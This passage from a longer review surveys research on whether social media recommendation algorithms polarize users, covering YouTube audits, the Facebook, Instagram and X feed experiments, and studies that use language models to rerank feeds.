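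The largest of these audits found that YouTube mostly gave partisans what they already watched. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets on 100 videos each. The first homepage suggestion was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing puppets, and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average slant hardly changed when the puppets followed 20 suggestions in a row, moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never made up more than 2.5% of suggestions, but over 32% of the puppets received at least one suggestion from them.

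Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, had 360 bots watch videos from six political classes. Most of the classified recommendations were from the same class as the video just watched. But bots watching far-left or far-right videos were also recommended more moderate videos from the same side, while bots watching ordinary left- or right-wing videos were recommended almost no far-left or far-right ones. Recommendations shifted towards the centre more for bots watching far-right videos than for those watching far-left videos.

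None of this shows how much the algorithm adds, because a partisan viewer might have found the same videos without it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) set out to measure the algorithm's effect using the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, 93 with mostly far-right news viewing and 32 with mostly centrist viewing. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed only YouTube's suggestions. One always took the top video in the sidebar (the list beside the video being played), another picked from the sidebar at random, and the third picked from the homepage at random.

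The researchers attributed the difference in partisanship between the first bot and each of the others to the person's own preference. On average, all three bots that followed suggestions watched less partisan videos than the person had. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60, but it did not grow as the bots followed more suggestions.

These findings are compatible with those of Haroon and colleagues. For example, a viewer left to choose might watch partisan videos 90% of the time, while 60% of YouTube's suggestions to that viewer are partisan. An audit would correctly show that most of the suggestions suit the viewer's politics, and a comparison with counterfactual bots would also correctly show that following them would make the viewing less partisan.

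Calling the difference "preference" is a problem, however, because the real people had YouTube's suggestions on their screens throughout the months in which they built up these histories. If the recommender had helped to form their taste for far-right videos, the method would count that influence as their own choice. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if such viewers let YouTube choose all their videos from now on, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never made suggestions.

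A second experiment tested how long an old preference continues to affect YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then watched videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed an occasional far-right video after 90. A longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but did not affect the sidebar. This adjustment helps viewers whose interests change, but not those who keep choosing the same side.

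### Newer audits

Those bots ran in early 2023 on desktop histories recorded after YouTube's major algorithm changes in 2019, so the results describe one period of a system that keeps changing. Such work has also become harder to repeat. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube has withdrawn the data access that made many of these audits possible.

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots with no viewing history to YouTube's French news section in over 12,000 sessions during the 2022 presidential campaign. Among political figures, those of the far left and far right were disproportionately visible, and they remained so when the bots followed autoplay. A recommender can therefore moderate what committed partisans watch and still show political extremes prominently to newcomers. However, the data are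 slightly older than the counterfactual-bot data and come from another country during an election.

YouTube can also use information other than viewing history. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had sock puppets read news articles on other websites and then return to YouTube. When the browser allowed tracking, the suggested videos became slightly more similar in wording to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a measure where identical texts score 1. There was no such increase when the browser blocked tracking. These results are preliminary, and a video debunking a false claim would also score as similar to it.

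How researchers train their bots can also affect the results. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok tailor content to an account's politics. Researchers who trained their bots only this way might wrongly conclude that political taste doesn't affect recommendations. Other researchers have used language models to reorder YouTube's suggestions, which tests a feed that YouTube could adopt rather than its current one.

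### Filtered news in Germany and the United States

In two experiments with written news, a filtered feed did make opinions more extreme. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, gave articles about migration to 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Other people had rated the articles in an earlier survey, which showed which ones appealed to left-wing, centrist, right-wing and politically uninterested readers. Participants repeatedly chose one of six articles to read. One feed suggested articles that the participant's own group had liked. A balanced feed took half of its suggestions from the favourites of other groups, and a third feed was random. The first two feeds also took account of what the participant had already picked.

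Afterwards, participants answered 12 questions about migration. The own-group feed made political moderates' attitudes more extreme than the random feed did. For someone exactly at the political centre, the regression results imply a rise in extremity of 0.13 points in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each. The effect seemed to disappear among people with stronger political views, but the difference between them and moderates was not statistically significant. Affective polarization did not rise in either country. In Germany, the balanced feed lowered it by about 5 points on a 100-point scale for people at the centre.

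The feeds in these experiments differed more, which may be one reason they found an effect on moderates in both countries when the video experiments mostly didn't. Centrist Americans read an average of 1.5 articles that their own group had liked when the feed was random and 4.5 when it was filtered, out of a maximum of 5. That is a far larger change than half a video. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced feed raised the number for centrist Americans just as much and had no detectable effect on extremity. Also, an article that a group liked doesn't necessarily argue for that group's side.

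### One session and several years

People use feeds for years, and the single sessions in these experiments can't show what years of use would do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not rule out effects of exposure over months or years, effects on a small and susceptible minority, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube. They note, however, that their sessions were long for the field. They reviewed persuasion experiments from the past decade of the journal that published their paper and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds. Many of those experiments found strong effects.

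That comparison is inconclusive because small effects may accumulate. In the closed-loop model with the slower weights discussed earlier (α and γ both at 0.015), slanted lists like these would move a random picker's opinion by less than 0.01 on the 0-to-1 index in one session, which is too little to detect. A permanent tilt of the same average size would move it by about 0.06, mostly within 100 videos. Those weights are assumptions, but under them a null result after five videos is compatible with a measurable effect after a few weeks.

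Effects may also fade between sessions, in which case years of viewing would add little. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, told *Research Record* that they could rule out "modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term", but that saying more might require assumptions about how persuasion decays (Pavlak, 2025). Liu and colleagues cite a longer study that points towards small effects, in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

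Liu and colleagues conclude that "the burden of proof for claims about algorithm-induced polarization has shifted". This is reasonable for the claim that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers, because some sign of that should have appeared in experiments of this size. It is less convincing for slow effects, which these experiments were not designed to detect. Testing for slow effects requires changing people's everyday feeds for weeks or months, long enough for viewers to start following new accounts that keep supplying content after the experiment ends.

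## Experiments that changed the feeds of Facebook and X users

Researchers have changed people's everyday feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X for weeks or months. The largest project ran during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, altered the feeds of consenting users, and academics from outside the company led the research. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not restrict the findings, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The project had nearly 200,000 participants in total, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

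### Two changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

In an experiment led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, some volunteers on Facebook and Instagram saw the newest posts first for three months, while others kept the usual ranked feed. Volunteers with the ranked feed spent, on average, 73% more time on the platforms each day than American monthly users in general. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which was about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

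On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content, normally 13.5% of the feed, by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6%, by 69%. It reduced uncivil posts, normally 3.2%, by 43%. Participants also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics reports no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge. The new feed was less hostile but also less reliable, so the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. The experiment tested Facebook's ranking as a whole and did not isolate the effect of seeing agreeable posts.

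Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, came closer to isolating the effect of like-minded sources. They used Facebook's estimates of each user's politics, and counted a friend, page or group as like-minded if it leaned clearly to the user's side. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of the 23,377 participants, including nonpolitical posts, because even those can carry political cues.

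Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts in the unchanged feeds and 36.2% in the altered ones. Posts from sources with no clear leaning made up most of the difference, rising from 25.6% to 35.9%, while posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants still preferred their own side. They became more likely to click on, like, comment on or share each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each opposing post.

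Surveys after the election included eight main measures of attitudes, among them affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the measures. The eighth estimate, 0.056, suggested that people's votes and views of candidates had become slightly more consistent with their ideology, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. None of the 272 subgroup comparisons was statistically significant.

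These results are hard to reconcile with the closed-loop model at its original weights. If a like-minded post counts as +1, an opposing post as −1 and any other post as 0, the average score of posts in the feed fell from 0.33 to 0.08. With α and γ equal, the model predicts that a reader's opinion will end up about 0.12 closer to the middle of the −1 to 1 scale. If opinions have a standard deviation of about 0.5, that shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, twice the largest effect consistent with the data.

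But this calculation counts every post as an argument, and only about 7% of the median user's feed was political. The average participant with an altered feed saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, of which perhaps three or four would have been political. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that most people get only a small part of their information from Facebook, and that people may be especially hard to persuade during a heated election campaign.

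### Subscribing to the other side's news

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, added news to people's feeds instead of moving posts down. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. Near the end, a random third got an offer to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*. Another third got an offer of conservative outlets, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, and the rest got no offer. About half of those offered outlets subscribed to at least one without being paid.

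The subscriptions also affected what people read outside Facebook. Over the next two weeks, the two groups with offers differed in the political slant of the news sites they visited. This difference was 14% as large as the one between liberals and conservatives in the group without an offer.

About two months later, 17,635 participants answered another survey. People who had been offered opposing outlets showed less affective polarization than people offered agreeable ones, by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between their feelings for the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller. Levy estimates the effect on those who subscribed at 0.96 degrees. For comparison, the same gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees in the United States from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey samples are included. Levy found no evidence that the outlets changed political opinions.

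People who received no offer were more likely to answer the later survey, which makes comparisons with them less reliable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that opposing and agreeable news had different effects, but weaker evidence about which of the two caused the difference.

Levy also found that Facebook showed people who had been offered opposing outlets substantially fewer posts from their new subscriptions than it showed people who had been offered agreeable ones. This is direct evidence that ranking can filter out disagreement even after a person has subscribed to opposing outlets. Levy thinks this is probably because Facebook uses people's past behaviour to personalize their news.

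The effect Levy found on affective polarization was small, but Nyhan and colleagues had enough participants to detect one of that size. However, their experiment mostly replaced like-minded posts on any subject with posts from sources in the middle, whereas Levy compared news from one side with news from the other.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments changed or removed a ranked feed that people already used. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using one. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between "For you", a ranked feed that included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and "Following", which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

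The researchers worked independently of X and recruited active American users through YouGov. They assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers analysed these two sets of people separately, which gave four groups:

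| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
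| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less favourable to Zelensky. With so many survey questions, a few differences could appear by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

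Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction. The published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the shift from switching the algorithm on. The two results therefore differ in more than statistical significance.

Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization, and the estimates for the two combined were within 0.004 standard deviations of zero. Gauthier and colleagues also found no significant effect on wellbeing from either switch. The University of St.Gallen, where Roland Hodler works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found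 that moving hostile posts up or down did change affective polarization on X.

### The accounts people followed

To find out what the algorithm showed, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. At the start, 784 people did so, and at the end, 599 did. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in their sources. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the ranked feed and 21.5% of the chronological one.

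Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has lasting effects because it introduces people to accounts they then follow. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The clearest increase was in following conservative activists. The switch had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed.

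Ruth's video app could affect her in the same way. If its ranking introduces her to a channel about router radiation and she subscribes, her subscription will keep bringing her the channel's videos even if she later switches to a chronological feed. On X, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

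When people who already used the ranked feed switched to the chronological one, the kinds of accounts they followed did not change significantly, which could explain why their attitudes stayed the same. The table is consistent with that explanation, because seven weeks on the ranked feed brought people new to it roughly level with those who had used it all along.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in attitudes. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed, so the difference between 8.0% and 11.7% amounts to about ten people. The researchers also randomized which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so the new accounts may have changed people's opinions, or people may have followed them because their opinions had already changed.

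### Confirmation bias or a push in one direction

The average political view moved right with the ranked feed. Republicans and independents accounted for the shift, and Democrats hardly changed, although there were too few people to test this difference reliably. If the feed had only reinforced what each person already believed, Democrats should have moved left and Republicans right, leaving the average almost unchanged.

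Confirmation bias may still have played a part. The effect on views of the Trump investigations was larger for opinions that fewer people held, which Gauthier and colleagues interpret as a sign that it was concentrated among loyal Trump supporters. These people probably disliked the investigations already. Gauthier and colleagues suggest more generally that Republicans and independents were easier to persuade because they were already more open to conservative messages, which would be a form of biased assimilation.

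But Democrats also saw far fewer conservative posts, which made up 9.3% of the political content in their ranked feeds, compared with 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats could therefore have changed less even if they read every post with an open mind. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't show both groups the same posts.

The ranked feed also didn't make political content much more one-sided for the people whose views shifted. Among Republicans and independents, the conservative share was 54.2% in the ranked feed and 52.4% in the chronological one. The ranked feed also replaced news organizations with activists, which may have mattered more.

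The ranked feed favoured activists who shared the user's politics, for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents. People who worry about filter bubbles expect this kind of narrowing, yet Democrats did not move detectably to the left. Across all users, the shares of posts from liberal and conservative activists each rose by about three percentage points, but only conservative activists gained followers. Liberal users may already have been following the liberal activists they liked, though the experiment did not test this.

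A ranking system can push opinion in one direction without being designed for a political purpose. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted highly engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in this setting. Ranking by engagement could favour other views elsewhere. Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found its ranking favoured right-wing content before he bought it.

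### Compliance, dropouts and a small group

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Of those who ran the browser extension, 89% were on the correct feed. The main results compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it, so lapses would normally make the effects look smaller.

Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 1,078 (about 18%) did not complete the second. Dropout rates were almost identical for the two assigned feeds, but about two percentage points higher among people who had to change feeds than among those who didn't. The researchers recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left, a method called Lee bounds, and concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

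A more serious limitation is that the "on" result depends on the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. The ranked feed was X's default, so these people had deliberately chosen the alternative. They were slightly older on average, more often had a college education and more often used X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two sets of users to resemble each other on such traits. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a strong wish to control what one reads, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these could contribute to the asymmetry.

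The asymmetry therefore comes from comparing different people. The researchers did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, which would have tested more directly whether its effect persists. Many of the people who began on the chronological feed had also probably seen the ranked one before they opted out of it. For them, the experiment was a return to the algorithm, so it may not show how the algorithm affects someone new to X.

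### What switching off leaves in place

Even with these limits, the X experiment changes how we can interpret the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram. The Facebook and Instagram participants had already been using ranked feeds. If those feeds had led them to new accounts and opinions, three months of chronological posts might not have undone either. The null result shows that removing the ranking did little during those months, but not that the ranking had never influenced anyone. In support, Gauthier and colleagues point out that people became less polarized in a 2018 experiment when they left Facebook altogether, which removed the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm.

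The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is harder to explain this way. The researchers moved down posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups that people already followed, which a chronological feed would have kept, and attitudes still did not change. One possibility is that opinions last without fresh support once people have formed them. Nyhan and colleagues, who chose to cut like-minded content for ethical reasons, warn that this might reduce polarization less than adding such content would increase it. Another possibility is that like-minded posts on Facebook never had much influence.

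The two experiments also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues measured whether people became more conservative, while several of Nyhan and colleagues' main measures tracked how closely people's views matched those of their own side. If everyone had moved slightly to the right, conservatives would have scored higher on such a measure and liberals lower, and the average could have stayed the same. But Nyhan and colleagues found no significant difference in effects between liberals and conservatives, so a large shift that the average hid is unlikely.

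None of these experiments changed the platform for everyone, so participants with chronological feeds still read posts written for an audience with ranked feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the experiment by Guess, Malhotra and Pan, noting that ranking may reward people for writing more divisive posts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) examines the whole network and finds that a chronological feed consistently makes debate less segregated, an effect not visible in individual users. This finding concerns who encounters whom and leaves open whether anyone's beliefs would change.

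Experiments on existing users also cannot remove any effects of their years of earlier use. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their experiment's effects depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but even the newest members had used it before the experiment began. They recommend longer experiments and experiments with new users, who would not yet have followed any accounts.

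## Feeds reranked by language models or mixed with random posts

Switching a feed to chronological order changes many things at once. Researchers can make narrower changes by using language models to read posts and video transcripts, such as moving only conspiracy videos or only hostile posts lower in the feed. A platform could use the same models to match its feed more closely to each user's past behaviour.

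Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested both reranking YouTube's suggestions with a language model and mixing in random videos. They used the viewing histories of American adults from 2021 and 2022, and the sidebar suggestions that the counterfactual-bot researchers had collected by replaying those histories. Each session consisted of ten videos that a person had watched in a row, up to 30 suggestions that YouTube then offered, and the video the person watched next. Ghasemian and colleagues kept only sessions with enough political content, which left 9,848 sessions from 97 people.

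For each session, a language model reordered the suggestions using short summaries of them and of the videos the person had watched. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to rank the suggestions only by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. In the other, they also told it to broaden the range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme content lower. They used both prompts with three models: OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, its more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights anyone can download.

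Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the study measures rankings, not beliefs.

### How to score a reordered list

Four of the measures give the probability that a target video ranks above a non-target video, so a random order scores about 0.5. For relevance, the target is the suggestion most similar in content to the video the person watched next. The targets for the other three measures are videos on the main topics of the person's recent viewing, videos from the person's political side, and conspiratorial or extreme videos. For example, a score of 0.71 for political side means that a video from the viewer's side ranks above a randomly chosen other video 71% of the time.

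The fifth measure is diversity. Ghasemian and colleagues sorted videos into five classes (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and calculated the Shannon entropy of the top of the list:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ · log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of videos in class *i*, and empty classes add nothing. These are the values for some possible top-five lists:

| Top five videos | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
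| 5 right | 0 |
| 3 right, 1 far right, 1 centre | 1.37 |
| 2 right, 2 far right, 1 centre | 1.52 |
| 1 from each class | 2.32 |

For the second list, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which contribute 0.44, 0.46 and 0.46. Entropy depends only on the shares, not on which classes they belong to. Three left-wing videos, one far-left and one centrist would also score 1.37, although a right-wing viewer would find much less to agree with. The study therefore measures political side separately.

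### Three models and two prompts

The main results cover 5,965 sessions from 76 people whose recent viewing leaned right. Far fewer sessions were left-leaning, and most of the conspiratorial and extreme videos were right-wing.

| Ranking | Relevance | Topic | Political side | Conspiratorial or extreme | Entropy of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.51 |
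| GPT-4o-mini, match only | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, match only | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.8, match only | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with limits | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with limits | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.8, with limits | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

When the prompt asked only for a match, all three models made the list more relevant and more one-sided. Entropy fell by about the difference between the third and second lists in the example, or roughly two videos in a top ten. A simpler program that ranked videos by text similarity, without a language model, also narrowed the list, scoring 0.69 for political side and 1.29 for entropy.

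GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up, but Sol did not. Sol's guardrails may be the reason. In a separate test that prompted for partisan content, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests, though the researchers could not observe whether the same guardrails affected its ordinary rankings. Neither the maker nor the model's age explains the difference, because GPT-4o-mini also comes from OpenAI and Qwen3.8 is as recent as Sol. A platform could therefore change how much conspiracy content its viewers see by switching models, even if it kept the same prompt.

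The prompt with limits ranked conspiratorial and extreme videos lower than YouTube did. Their share of the top five, counting higher positions more heavily, fell from 20% in YouTube's order to 10% with both OpenAI models and 15% with Qwen3.8. The request for breadth reversed most of the narrowing that the match-only prompt had caused, but it did not make the lists detectably more diverse than YouTube's.

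The limits lowered relevance by 0.07 to 0.09 and topic match by 0.03 to 0.06, compared with the match-only prompt. Ghasemian and colleagues stress that the lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's. This is a weak comparison, because YouTube's ranking apparently relies on other signals, such as popularity. In 106 sessions, the suggestions included the video the person watched next, so the researchers could score each ranking on that video. YouTube's order scored 0.70, the match-only prompt 0.72 and the prompt with limits 0.59. These sessions come from only 18 people, and the comparison favours YouTube, whose own suggestions may have led people to the video. Still, the limits might hurt a platform's recommendations more than the main results indicate.

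The labels for extreme content are also rough. GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and when people checked a sample of 300 videos, they disagreed with 38% of its positive labels. The human annotators often disagreed with each other too.

### When topic outweighs politics

In real sessions, videos on a familiar topic often also come from the viewer's political side. To separate the effect of topic from that of political side, the researchers built viewing histories of only far-left or only far-right videos about abortion, immigration or elections. The models then had to choose between videos on the same topic from the opposite side and videos on other topics from the same side.

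On abortion and immigration, all three models favoured videos that matched the viewer's topic over those that matched the viewer's political side. Topic scores ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, so videos from the opposing side rose to the top. On elections, topic scores fell to between 0.33 and 0.63, and in most cases the models favoured the viewer's side instead, although the prompt didn't mention politics. Ghasemian and colleagues think topic was a weaker guide there because videos about elections also discuss immigration, abortion and the economy.

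When every candidate was on the same topic, all the models favoured the viewer's side. A person who watches one-sided videos about abortion might therefore get opposing videos if the only alternatives are videos on other subjects, but not if there are plenty of agreeable videos about abortion, which is probably the more common case on a platform as large as YouTube.

### Random strangers on climate policy

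Adding random posts is simpler than having a language model judge each one, and in the closed-loop model it moderates the reader's opinion. *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this on 163 Americans in a simulated social network. In each of five rounds, participants rated a statement about spending money on climate change from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) and explained their rating. They then read three other people's answers and could change their own rating. Finally, they saw six people's answers and chose three people to follow.

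The software recommended people with similar views to one group of 82 participants, who in the next round read the answers of the people they had followed. The other group, of 81, received random recommendations and read the answers of only one person they had followed and two people picked at random.

The researchers studied belief rigidity, meaning how reluctant people are to change their stance when they meet new information. The random group changed 27.4% of their ratings and the other group changed 22.9%. This difference was not statistically significant; with about 400 ratings per group, it would have had to be at least six percentage points. The measure also counts any change of rating, including one that brings a person closer to people who already mostly agree.

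In both groups, people who changed their ratings tended to move towards the average of the answers they had read. Proma and colleagues conclude that other people's opinions influence us whether or not they resemble our own. But part of this movement towards the average could be a statistical artefact. Someone who carelessly chooses 6, the highest rating, can only read answers that are equal or lower and can only revise downwards, even if those answers have no influence.

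The groups differed more clearly in whom they followed. The random group followed people who were 1.55 points away from them on average, compared with 1.20 in the other group. Proma and colleagues interpret this as greater openness, but the random group also had more varied people to choose from. The people recommended to them were about 1.8 points away on average, compared with 1.2 in the other group, and participants tended to choose the closer ones. This selective exposure cancelled roughly two-fifths of the variety that the random recommendations added.

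University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* (2026) presents the published version of the study more confidently. It quotes Proma as saying that with more randomization, users "become more open to differing views". In the 2024 results, random recommendations increased exposure to other views during a one-hour session, but there was little evidence that people became more willing to change their minds.

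### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Whether a random post is friendly or hostile may matter more than whether the reader agrees with it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effect of hostile posts on 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

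Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their "For you" feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of the treatment groups for a week.

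In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a second experiment, with 529 people, it added such posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to match the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that they had removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

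The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100 degrees. Those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those shown more were 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. While scrolling, participants also felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more, but these emotional effects did not last until the final survey.

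Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But increasing and decreasing exposure had opposite effects, which is harder to attribute to chance. About 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience, so probably few guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The final survey question measured only warmth towards the other party, which is half of affective polarization as defined earlier, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's policy opinions changed.

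Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in users' warmth toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees.

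Two of the five individually had a detectable effect. One moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, and the other added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative position, and had no detectable effect on polarization. But all five estimates were in the same direction, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

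Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, especially with the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. They spent about 0.4 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.3 minutes more on X, so a less polarizing feed doesn't always reduce the time users spend on a platform.

### Can opposing views harden opinion?

The best-known evidence against adding opposing views comes from a Twitter experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations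 and campaign groups on the other side.

Republicans who received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans who didn't, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which was not distinguishable from zero. Researchers call it a backfire effect when contrary information strengthens the view it opposes.

Bail and colleagues also estimated a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every question about the bot's tweets. This is weak evidence that closer attention made the backfire stronger, because only 53 people were in that group and the method produces larger estimates when compliance is defined more strictly. It attributes the difference among everyone who received the offer to the people who complied, so when fewer people count as compliers, the estimated effect on each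 of them is larger.

The bots added political content as well as disagreement, and the experiment had no bot that retweeted the participant's own side. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that more political content of any kind might have caused the shift. They add that the bots retweeted prominent figures, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, and that participants might have ignored the messages if they had not been paid.

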